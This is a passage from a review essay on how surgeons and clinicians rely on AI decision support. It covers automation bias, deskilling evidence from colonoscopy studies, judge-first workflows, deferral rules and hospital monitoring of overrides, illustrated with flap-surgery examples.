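The explanation may also poorly reflect how the AI reached its answer, because many programs produce it afterwards with a separate calculation. Sánchez points out that a tiny change to the image can alter such explanations, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations for the same answer.

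Explanations made no significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, perhaps because they help in some cases and harm in others. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, as they should. But they sometimes made clinicians more willing to accept wrong advice.

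The content of the explanation probably matters. Suppose software recommends a perforator because it is wide and takes a short route through the muscle. That explanation would sound just as convincing if the software had measured a vein by mistake. If the software also shows the slice of the scan where it took the measurement, the surgeon can see the mistake.

### What clinicians say they trust

*Artificial intelligence in ophthalmology* (Yousef, Shdeifat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 353 medical students and 172 ophthalmologists, including residents. Of the ophthalmologists, 94% said they trusted human judgement over AI. But 72% of them sided with the AI in a scenario where a clinician favoured refractive surgery, which reduces the need for glasses, and the AI advised against it. When the AI recommended the surgery and the clinician advised against it, 91% of all respondents sided with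 the clinician.

In both situations, most respondents chose not to operate. Their answers may therefore reflect caution over elective surgery more than trust in either adviser. If aesthetic surgeons think the same way, software that advises against a facelift will influence them more than software that recommends one.

The survey used a convenience sample and imagined situations. Its table also lists 35 of the 172 ophthalmologists as over 80 years old, which is hard to believe.

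Experiments are a better guide to what clinicians do than a general preference for human judgement, and they often show more reliance on AI than that preference would suggest. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable. Surgeons may also overrate their ability to catch errors. In a survey cited by Aylmore and colleagues, 83% of 242 orthopaedic surgeons considered themselves above-average diagnosticians, and none considered themselves below average.

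### Turning down good advice

Clinicians also reject advice that would have helped them. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes an experiment in which dermatologists made a decision, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds.

| Before the advice | Cases | Switched to the AI's answer | Kept their own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
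| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) | 1,245 (90%) |
| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 569 | 82 (14%) | 487 (86%) |

The dermatologists mostly ignored the AI. In nearly 2,000 disagreements with it, they gained 139 right answers by changing their answer and lost 82, a net gain of 57. If they had accepted the AI's answer every time, they would have gained 815. They were slightly more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, so they showed little ability to tell good advice from bad.

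Something similar may explain why doctors gained so little from GPT-4 in the trial where the model did much better alone, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). According to Sánchez, the researchers suggested, but did not test, that some doctors dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression.

Seeing an AI system make mistakes can lead to this kind of distrust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after an error, even when the system was performing as expected. A surgeon might rely on a flap monitor for months, see it miss one blocked vein and then start ignoring its alarms.

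A general warning to distrust AI is therefore a poor solution. It might have saved some of the 82 answers the dermatologists lost, but it would also have put the 139 they gained at risk. In the pair formula, it would raise *w* but lower *c*.

### How often it happens outside an experiment

Critics of these experiments point out that the AI is wrong far more often in them than a good system would be. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong in the 40 cases that formed the main part of their test, and the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms that Taib and colleagues selected. The error rate greatly affects the total harm. Inexperienced readers in the first study would have had an overall accuracy of about 62% in those 40 cases, compared with about 77% if only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and the readers had followed them just as readily.

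The share of wrong suggestions that radiologists accept may depend on how often the suggestions are wrong. A radiologist who gets a wrong suggestion every three or four cases has reason to stay suspicious. If errors were rarer, she might look less carefully and accept a larger share of them, as might a surgeon who watches a thousand good stitches before a bad one.

In the knee-ligament study described by Leivaditis and colleagues, clinicians made about 92 fewer errors per 1,000 cases with AI, even though automation bias caused about 16. The bias affected clinicians at every level of experience. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians replaced their own correct decision with the computer's wrong one in 6% of cases.

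Some systems in real use have been as bad as the planted ones. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez notes that clinicians had used it routinely without recognising how poor it was, because each saw the alerts one patient at a time. A surgeon who does 50 free flaps a year would have the same difficulty judging a flap monitor. If 10% of her flaps developed problems, she would see five such cases a year, and a monitor that misses a third of cases on average would still have about a 13% chance of catching all five.

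## Loss of skill and the training of surgeons

A surgeon who suspects that a flap monitor is wrong has to examine the flap and trust her own judgement over the monitor's reading. She may be unable to do this because she has lost the skill for lack of practice, which is called deskilling, or because she trained in a hospital that always used cameras to monitor flaps and never learned it. A deskilled surgeon remembers being better and can probably recover with practice, but a surgeon who never had the skill has no earlier performance to compare with her own. Vaishya and Vaish (2026) make a similar point about trainees in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*. An experienced surgeon can test a recommendation against years of her own cases, but a resident who always sees the software's plan first may become good at checking plans without learning to make one.

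Surgeons can also lose judgement and manual skill separately. A surgeon who sews arteries every week but always accepts the software's choice of vessel may keep her manual skill but lose the ability to choose. She needs both to take over from a robot midway through a stitch. For now, judgement is more at risk, because surgeons still do nearly all the sewing. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026) call the loss of manual skill through AI plausible but not yet established in heart surgery.

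Surgeons will mostly need their own skills in the hardest cases. *The digital scalpel* (O'Keeffe, 2026) notes that researchers have tested software for recognising anatomy in gallbladder surgery almost entirely on uninflamed gallbladders, where a good surgeon least needs help. If surgeons come to rely on it in these easy cases, they will get less practice and then face the inflamed gallbladders on their own.

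### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish clinics introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies that doctors did without AI after its introduction with those from the three months before. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the change, while the doctors got used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

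| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Colonoscopies that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The share of patients found to have an adenoma fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so the ones they missed were probably less dangerous, although advanced adenomas were too rare for a precise comparison.

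Most of the fall came from a few doctors. The rate for the five women among the 19 fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, though the difference between these falls could be chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about 2 points instead of 6. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more, but they started with a much higher rate, and unusually high rates tend to fall on their own. Budzyń and colleagues suggest this explanation, regression to the mean, for the large falls at the two clinics with the highest starting rates.

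### The critics and the reply

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the doctors may have been tired or rushed, because the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382. The doctors' total workload may have risen much less, though, because the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for patients on the waiting list. But those patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that the adjustment missed. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

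Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may only have changed their habits. A doctor used to waiting for a box on the screen may search less actively on a day when none will appear. Her patients are no better off than if she had lost the skill, but she could correct a habit much faster than she could relearn a skill.

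The journal printed several letters under the study's title, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). In another, Levartovsky and Kopylov cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on, which fits the idea of a changed habit. They also objected that the study left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are hard to see. The Polish team replied that the loss could be larger for these lesions. They described their study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result, and called for rigorous trials.

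The reply also repeats a concern about the trials that showed a benefit from AI in colonoscopy. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, the unaided group in such a trial does worse than doctors who hadn't been using AI would, and the benefit looks too large. In the Polish clinics, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced. Afterward, they found them in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could be due to chance. If it was real, either the doctors were searching less carefully even with AI on, or something unrelated to AI had lowered detection for everyone.

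### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

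| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, which just excludes a fall as large as the Polish one. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill, since about 17 months passed between the first and last phases.

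The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they were largely ignoring it, they had little to unlearn. The Norwegian study also counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a loss confined to smaller ones.

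*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at one Japanese centre, is closer to the Polish arrangement because only half of the examination rooms had AI. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the software and that none of the doctors were beginners.

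The patients in the two kinds of room may also have differed. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out that doctors found more cancers without AI, and suggest that AI distracts them with trivial growths. The researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. Because the cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, the team thinks it more likely that the groups differed than that doctors missed them. If sicker patients went to the rooms without AI, that would also have raised unaided detection and could have hidden some deskilling.

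### Learning from an AI tutor

Trainees can also use AI as a teacher. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) randomised medical students to learn brain tumour removal on a simulator with an AI tutor, a human expert teaching remotely, or no feedback. The students made five practice attempts, each followed by feedback, and then performed a harder, realistic operation (*Selected abstracts from the 2021 simulation summit*, 2021). Because feedback came after each attempt, the students had to operate without prompting.

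In a later trial with 97 trainees, *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, the AI gave one group feedback while they operated. This group did better on a composite score than trainees with an instructor in the room and trainees with no real-time feedback. But experts who did not know which group a trainee was in rated the AI-taught and human-taught groups about the same (4.30 and 4.11 on a standard scale of technical skill). The AI's advantage may therefore lie in aspects of performance that the score measured but experienced surgeons would not weigh heavily.

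*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a 2026 review, describes a trial by Giglio and colleagues in which trainees learned most from an expert who used an AI's measurements to give her own advice. They learned less from the AI alone and from an expert who read out the AI's words, so the gain seems to have come from the expert adapting the advice to the trainee. In another trial in the review, students who added AI self-assessment to an expert's teaching scored higher in a practical exam, and the gain grew with each extra session, up to three.

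The trial with real-time feedback fitted practice and the final operation into 90 minutes, so it can't show what trainees remembered a month later. Velicki and colleagues warn that someone who gets constant step-by-step prompts may complete an operation without forming a lasting understanding of the anatomy or of what to do when something goes wrong. The critical test, in their view, is how trainees perform without the prompts.

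One colonoscopy study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), followed trainees for longer. It compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, over the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did without AI after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. They also spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps a habit they had picked up from the software's frequent alerts. The study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to a training method. The paper cites detection rates from 14% to 36% among trainees, so two groups of three could easily differ by 5 points even if training with AI made no difference.

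### Judging a flap and choosing its vessels

None of these studies measured a plastic surgeon's skills, but they suggest how skills might be lost. In a unit that does 50 free flaps a year and checks each one 43 times, staff examine a flap 2,150 times a year. If they examined flaps only when a monitor with 98% specificity raised an alarm, they would do so about 50 times a year. They would rarely see a normal flap, and a new nurse would have little chance to learn the normal range of colours, which helps in recognising a blocked vein.

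The same monitor could also help to teach junior doctors. In a unit with five failing flaps a year, each doctor sees very few, but she could study a hundred in an afternoon from a collection of monitor photographs with known outcomes. She would still have to learn at the bedside how a swollen flap feels.

When a surgeon reads a scan starting from the software's map, she still practises comparing the perforators but gets out of practice at finding them. She needs to find perforators herself only when the map has left out a good one, and she can't tell from the map that this has happened.

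To test whether surgeons lose these skills, researchers could randomise them to plan with or without the map for six months, then have them all mark the same unfamiliar scans unaided, and repeat the test three months later. If a gap between the groups closed by the second test, that would point to a temporary effect. A similar trial could test nurses and junior doctors on photographs of flaps. Such trials would also show how much practice is enough to keep the skills, which the colonoscopy studies don't.

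### Ways to keep a skill

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. However, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, and if the fall in detection was real deskilling, that much practice did not prevent it. Switching off a useful program also deprives that day's patients of its help. With a scan, the surgeon can avoid this by marking the perforators herself before she opens the software's map. This takes her some extra time, but the patient still benefits from the software. Vaishya and Vaish propose the same order for trainees, who would then have to explain what the AI added and where it might be wrong.

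Periodic unaided tests are hard to do well. To have an 80% chance of showing that one doctor's detection rate had fallen from 28% to 22%, an audit would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from before the fall and 800 from after. The Polish doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after. Testing with saved cases is faster because the set can include many more problems than a normal week. If a nurse recognised 45 of 50 blocked flaps last year and 35 of 50 similar ones this year, the drop is unlikely to be chance. But people concentrate when they know they are being tested, so the test would detect a loss of skill but could easily miss a habit of paying less attention in routine work.

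Keeping AI away from early trainees has the least support. Among the Norwegian doctors, only the less experienced found more polyps with AI, and they did no worse afterwards. The simulator trials suggest that AI feedback helps beginners learn. Vaishya and Vaish worry about AI that answers before the trainee has thought, but a training programme can withhold the AI's answer until the trainee has committed to her own. That seems better than a ban, though none of these studies compared showing the AI's answer before and after the trainee gives hers.

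For manual skill, Velicki and colleagues want trainees to rehearse failures, including lost navigation, wrong prompts, broken devices and emergency conversion to open surgery. A microsurgery trainee could practise taking over a half-finished stitch on a model vessel, since she might otherwise first face that situation in a patient.

### Skills that surgeons could give up

Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation" for what happens when a tool reliably does part of a job. Clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, as people did with arithmetic once they had calculators. The researchers consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities clinicians need when the tool is missing or wrong.

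Surgeons can safely lose some skills but not others. They used to thread their own needles, and now most sutures come with the needle attached. Few people miss the skill, because a surgeon with a faulty suture can open another packet. Keyhole surgery has also made open gallbladder removal uncommon, but surgeons still turn to it when the keyhole operation goes badly, and they then have to perform it with little practice.

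By that standard, a plastic surgeon could probably stop measuring vessel widths by hand, because if the software fails, a radiologist can do the measuring and the operation can wait a day. Judging a flap by eye is a skill worth keeping, because staff use it to check the monitor's alarms and to notice problems the monitor has missed, and a failing flap needs urgent treatment.

Patients can benefit overall from AI even if doctors lose some of their unaided skill. Suppose that unaided detection really did fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and that doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients when they had AI. Overall detection would then rise as long as doctors used AI in more than 44% of colonoscopies. If they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients with AI, as the Polish doctors did, overall detection would fall even if they always used it.

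## Designing a check that catches errors

A surgeon who has kept all her skills can still approve a bad plan if she has only two minutes to review it and nothing to compare it with. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for an American society of endoscopic surgeons, warns that surgical AI relies on the surgeon's critical oversight, which her own biases can undermine. She may follow the output too readily, or notice only the parts that agree with a diagnosis she has already made.

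### What the surgeon needs

To catch an error, a surgeon needs evidence that does not come from the software. As an invented example, suppose the software picks a poor vessel in 10 of 100 flap plans. If the surgeon checks each plan against her own evidence, she might miss two of the ten bad plans, which then reach the operating theatre. If she checks against the software's own map, which repeats the mistake, she might miss seven.

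The surgeon also needs time and competence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, participants shifted their estimates towards the AI's output, especially under time pressure. More experienced participants relied on it less. A surgeon who spots a mistake can't prevent harm unless she has the authority to reject the plan. She also needs feedback on past decisions to learn which of her doubts were justified.

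Here is how these needs apply when software drafts a plan for a breast reconstruction with abdominal tissue:

| Need | A weak check | A stronger check |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | She looks at the software's 3D map | She reads the original scan and listens to the vessels with a Doppler probe |
| Time | The plan arrives on the morning of surgery | The plan arrives days earlier, and she has time set aside for it |
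| Competence | She has not marked a scan unaided for a year | She regularly marks scans herself |
| Authority to refuse | Approval takes one click and refusal takes a written report | Refusal is as easy as approval, and a junior doctor can also stop the plan |
| Feedback | She hears only about flaps that fail | After each operation, she compares the vessels she found with the map |

Even the stronger check can miss a good perforator that the map has left out, unless she also searches where the map shows nothing.

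Several designs aim to make this kind of checking more likely. Researchers have run randomised experiments on clinicians, using written cases instead of patients, to test prompts, AI abstention and workflows in which the clinician judges the case before seeing the AI's answer. Screening out unsuitable inputs and monitoring overrides across a hospital are still mostly proposals. There appears to be no published trial of any of these designs on flap plans.

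### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In a judge-first workflow, the surgeon records her own decision before she sees the software's answer. She can then compare the two, and the record shows whether she changed her mind.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians who judged a case before seeing the AI's answer with physicians who saw the answer first. Seventy American physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the physicians' and point out disagreements. Those who judged first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians using ordinary resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored about 9 points higher than the group that judged first.

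This result is better than the earlier GPT-4 trial's, which found almost no gain on the same cases. The structured comparison may explain the improvement, but the new trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot for comparison. The researchers also planted no errors, so the trial can't show whether judging first protects against wrong advice, which is the main reason to judge first.

The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* also made their own judgments before seeing the AI's advice. Their accuracy then rose only from 63% to 65%. It rose by about 3 points when the advice was right and fell by 7 when the advice was wrong. Committing to an answer first may be one reason they mostly ignored the AI, but the study had no group that saw the advice first for comparison.

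The AI's judgement also has to be independent. In a sample of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's output included all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% of the time when the physician went first. Agreement is weak confirmation when the AI has already received the physician's answer.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using simulations with 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. They gave each model a clinician's notes and told it to do its own analysis. When the notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models' rate of including it fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate fell by almost 30 points, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro was unaffected. Newer models may resist better, but the surgeon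 can avoid the problem by giving the model the patient's details without her own plan. If she has already mentioned her plan, she can add that she is unsure of it. In three of the models, expressing uncertainty like this recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes.

Surgeons who make their own assessment before consulting AI may also reassure patients. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read imagined consultations disliked diagnostic AI less when the physician made an assessment first.

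### Prompts that force a second look

A prompt can interrupt the surgeon when she and the software disagree and make her reconsider before she continues. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested prompts about responsibility on 96 physicians in China. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw GPT-5.2's advice on each and could then revise their answers. The four groups differed only in what the system told them about responsibility:

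| Message to the physician | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| No message | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developer share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| A reminder of responsibility when the physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference, while the reminder at the point of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points. But reminded physicians also changed their diagnoses more often than those who got no message. Liu and Wu do not report how often the AI was right, so the gain may have come from accepting good advice instead of catching bad advice. The groups were also small, with 24 physicians in each.

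A prompt of this kind can't catch an error that the surgeon and the software share, because there is no disagreement to trigger it. Prompts can also backfire. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give LLMs in making decisions, cites work in which measures meant to force people to think made automation bias worse.

A specific question may work better than a general warning. If the surgeon marked a vessel that is missing from the software's plan, the prompt could show her that part of the scan and ask whether the vessel is there. A fair test of this proposal would include plans with planted errors.

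### Showing the software's uncertainty

If software shows how likely it is to be wrong, the surgeon can spend her time on the doubtful cases. This works only if its estimates are well calibrated.

The evidence that such displays help is weak. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average in the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that AI systems, LLMs in particular, can make mistakes with high confidence and less predictably than people do. A high confidence score on a wrong answer could make the surgeon check less.

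The surgeon also can't tell from a single figure for the whole plan where to look. The software could instead mark the stretch of vessel it could not trace clearly, so that she could go straight to that part of the scan.

Asking an LLM the same question several times gives another measure of uncertainty. Lopez and colleagues gave models notes that contained harmful suggestions and ran each case 20 times. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the suggestions that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. Keeping only suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs cut this to 5.3%. This filter can't remove an error that the model makes every time, and it would also discard a good idea that appeared in only a few runs.

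### Refusing unsuitable inputs

Some errors begin before the AI analyses anything. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on who did the scan. Five patients are too few for a precise estimate, but view, pressure and focus all affect the image the AI receives.

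Li and Wang propose that software check the quality of its input and give no output when the input is unsuitable. Before drafting a flap plan, it could check that the CT slices are thin enough, that the patient kept still and that the dye had reached the arteries. It could also stop if the patient has had a type of abdominal surgery absent from its training data.

These checks don't depend on the AI's confidence in its answer, so they can stop a confident mistake. But they cover only the problems the developers thought of, and strict limits would prevent the software from helping patients with unusual anatomy.

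### When the AI should hand over a case

Deferral is a broader rule that compares the AI with the surgeon. The AI hands over a case when the expected harm of its answering alone is greater than the expected harm of the surgeon's decision plus the cost of her time:

*H*(AI) > *H*(surgeon) + *C*

The expected harm *H* is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm the error would do, and *C* is the cost of the surgeon's time. Suppose software marks the perforators on a scan, and its map goes straight into the plan unless the software sends the scan to the surgeon. In this invented example, a wrong map does 100 points of harm and *C* is 2 points.

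| Scan | AI's chance of error | Surgeon's chance of error | Harm if AI answers | Harm if surgeon answers, plus time | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3% | 5% | 3 | 7 | AI |
| Slightly blurred | 8% | 7% | 8 | 9 | AI |
| Badly blurred | 20% | 10% | 20 | 12 | Surgeon |

The surgeon is a little more accurate than the AI on the slightly blurred scan, but not by enough to justify her time. If a wrong map did 500 points of harm, the figures would be 40 and 37, and the AI should hand the scan to her.

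The rule fails when the AI's confidence is wrong. Suppose old scars have rerouted the vessels in a patient's abdomen, and the software estimates a 3% chance of error when the true chance is 20%. It keeps the case because 3 points is less than the surgeon's 12, so she never sees the scan. With an accurate estimate, the software would have compared 20 with 12 and sent the scan to her.

An overall test of calibration might not reveal this. Say the software gives each of 1,000 scans a 3% chance of error, and 30 of the maps are wrong, as predicted. If 50 of those patients had scarred abdomens, they could account for 10 of the errors, a rate of 20%, while the other 950 had a rate of about 2%. The hospital would find the problem only by counting the errors in patients with scarred abdomens separately.

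The surgeon's chance of error can also change because the AI has handed over the case. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 clinicians, who judged written cases of patients struggling to breathe and chose treatments for up to three causes. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong ones and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The table covers the decisions for which the system would withhold the prediction.

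| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Tiredness could also explain part of the difference, since everyone did the cases without AI first. Clinicians who had used decision support before were much less affected, but the study was not designed to compare them with those who hadn't.

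The test favored the AI because the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. In practice, software has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong.

In the flap example, this could reverse the decision about the badly blurred scan. If the handover itself raised the surgeon's chance of error from 10% to 19%, her harm plus time would be 21 points, and the AI should have kept the scan. If the software marked four vessels on the right of the abdomen and handed over the left, she might take the unmarked left side to have no good vessels. A label reading "not assessed" might help, but the clinicians in the experiment also had a clear message.

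### Failures that no single clinician can see

All of these designs improve decisions about one patient at a time. Some failures become visible only across many patients, as with the Epic Sepsis Model. Its results on 38,455 hospital stays (33% sensitivity, 83% specificity and a 12% positive predictive value, according to Sánchez) imply that about 66 in every 1,000 stays involved sepsis:

| Per 1,000 stays | Epic Sepsis Model | A better model, with 80% sensitivity |
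|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged | 22 | 53 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 44 | 13 |
| False alerts | 159 | 159 |

A doctor who looks after 100 of these patients would get about 18 alerts, 2 of them real. With the better model in the table, she would get about 21, 5 of them real. No matter how carefully she examined each patient, she would see too few cases to reliably tell the two models apart.

The missed cases are even harder for her to notice because nothing appears on the screen. If she recognises sepsis from a patient's fever and low blood pressure, she treats it and has no reason to check whether the software raised an alert. To measure sensitivity, someone has to find every patient who had sepsis and then check which of them the software flagged.

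Sánchez also describes a program that selected patients for extra care using their past medical costs as a measure of illness. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor could not have seen this problem from one patient's score. Similarly, a flap monitor could miss blocked vessels more often in patients with dark skin without any one surgeon noticing.

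### What a hospital should record

To find such failures, a hospital needs to know the surgeon's first decision, the AI's output, the final decision and the outcome for each case. Li and Wang propose recording the two decisions and the AI's output, then counting how often clinicians change a right decision to a wrong one and the reverse. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) uses similar measures, called the misleading rate and the correction rate, to study how physicians respond to an AI agent.

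Many hospitals might find it easier to record only overrides, but a low override rate is ambiguous. The surgeons may be approving everything without looking, or the software may be good. Sánchez adds that the cases may be simple, or that the system may give clinicians no real opportunity to disagree. A high rate could mean careful checking or irritation with too many alerts. In this invented example, surgeons at two hospitals override 2% of 500 plans:

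| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's plan was wrong | 12 | 60 |
| Surgeon's first decision differed from the AI's | 40 | 90 |
| Surgeon kept her own decision (override) | 10 | 10 |
| Surgeon changed a wrong decision to a right one | 29 | 45 |
| Surgeon changed a right decision to a wrong one | 1 | 35 |
| AI errors in the final plan | 3 | 51 |

Surgeons caught 9 of the AI's 12 errors at Hospital A but only 9 of 60 at Hospital B. The override rate does not show this difference, and neither would a record that left out the surgeon's first decision or the outcome.

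Outcomes are the hardest data to collect, since surgeons can't learn from an operation how an unused vessel would have done. The hospital could ask a second surgeon to mark a sample of scans without seeing the AI's plan or the first surgeon's choice. The sample should include plans where the surgeon and the AI agreed, since both may have been wrong. A unit that does 50 free flaps a year would need ten years to collect 500 plans, so hospitals would have to pool their records.

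Sánchez suggests testing software locally in "silent mode" before its launch, so that it runs on real patients but clinicians don't see its output. After launch, Li and Wang want hospitals to track changes in equipment, staff and software version, and to agree beforehand on what would make them return to an earlier version. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that if each department buys its own AI, nobody may have a view of the risks across the hospital. These proposals are sensible, but there is little evidence yet on how well they would work.

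### What checking costs

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who followed the instructions spent about a minute and a half longer on each case when they judged it before the AI did (723 seconds versus 631). Marking a whole CT scan would take more time than that. If it took ten minutes, surgeons at Hospital A would spend about 83 hours on 500 plans and catch nine errors, or roughly nine hours per error. That would be worthwhile if most of those errors would have led to lost flaps, but much less so if they would only have made the operation a little longer.

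Prompts take less time but annoy people. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 emergency and intensive care clinicians for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, and 10 preferred opt-in alerts. If a recommendation takes effect only when the clinician accepts it, ignoring it avoids the harm of a wrong recommendation but also loses the benefit of a right one.

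A prompt that works at first may also stop working. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes non-AI prompts in health records meant to improve treatment of older adults with diabetes. In two pilot clinics, the prompts raised adherence to a guideline by about 5 percentage points, but the full randomised trial found no effect.

The greatest harm may come from surgeons turning down good advice. At Hospital B, a rule that made surgeons keep their first decisions would have prevented 35 changes from right to wrong but also 45 from wrong to right, leaving patients with ten more bad plans. A useful check has to help the surgeon tell harmful changes from helpful ones, for example by sending her back to the scan or the Doppler probe whenever she and the software disagree.

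## Who is responsible: law, regulation and consent

Suppose a woman loses her new breast three days after a reconstruction. Planning software had recommended a vessel on the left of her abdomen, but an old scar had cut off part of its blood supply. The manufacturer had never tested the software on scarred abdomens and mentioned this only deep in the manual. The hospital bought the software without asking about this limitation, and nobody told the surgeon about it. The surgeon used a Doppler probe and heard a faint pulse over the recommended vessel and a stronger one nearby, but she followed the recommendation.

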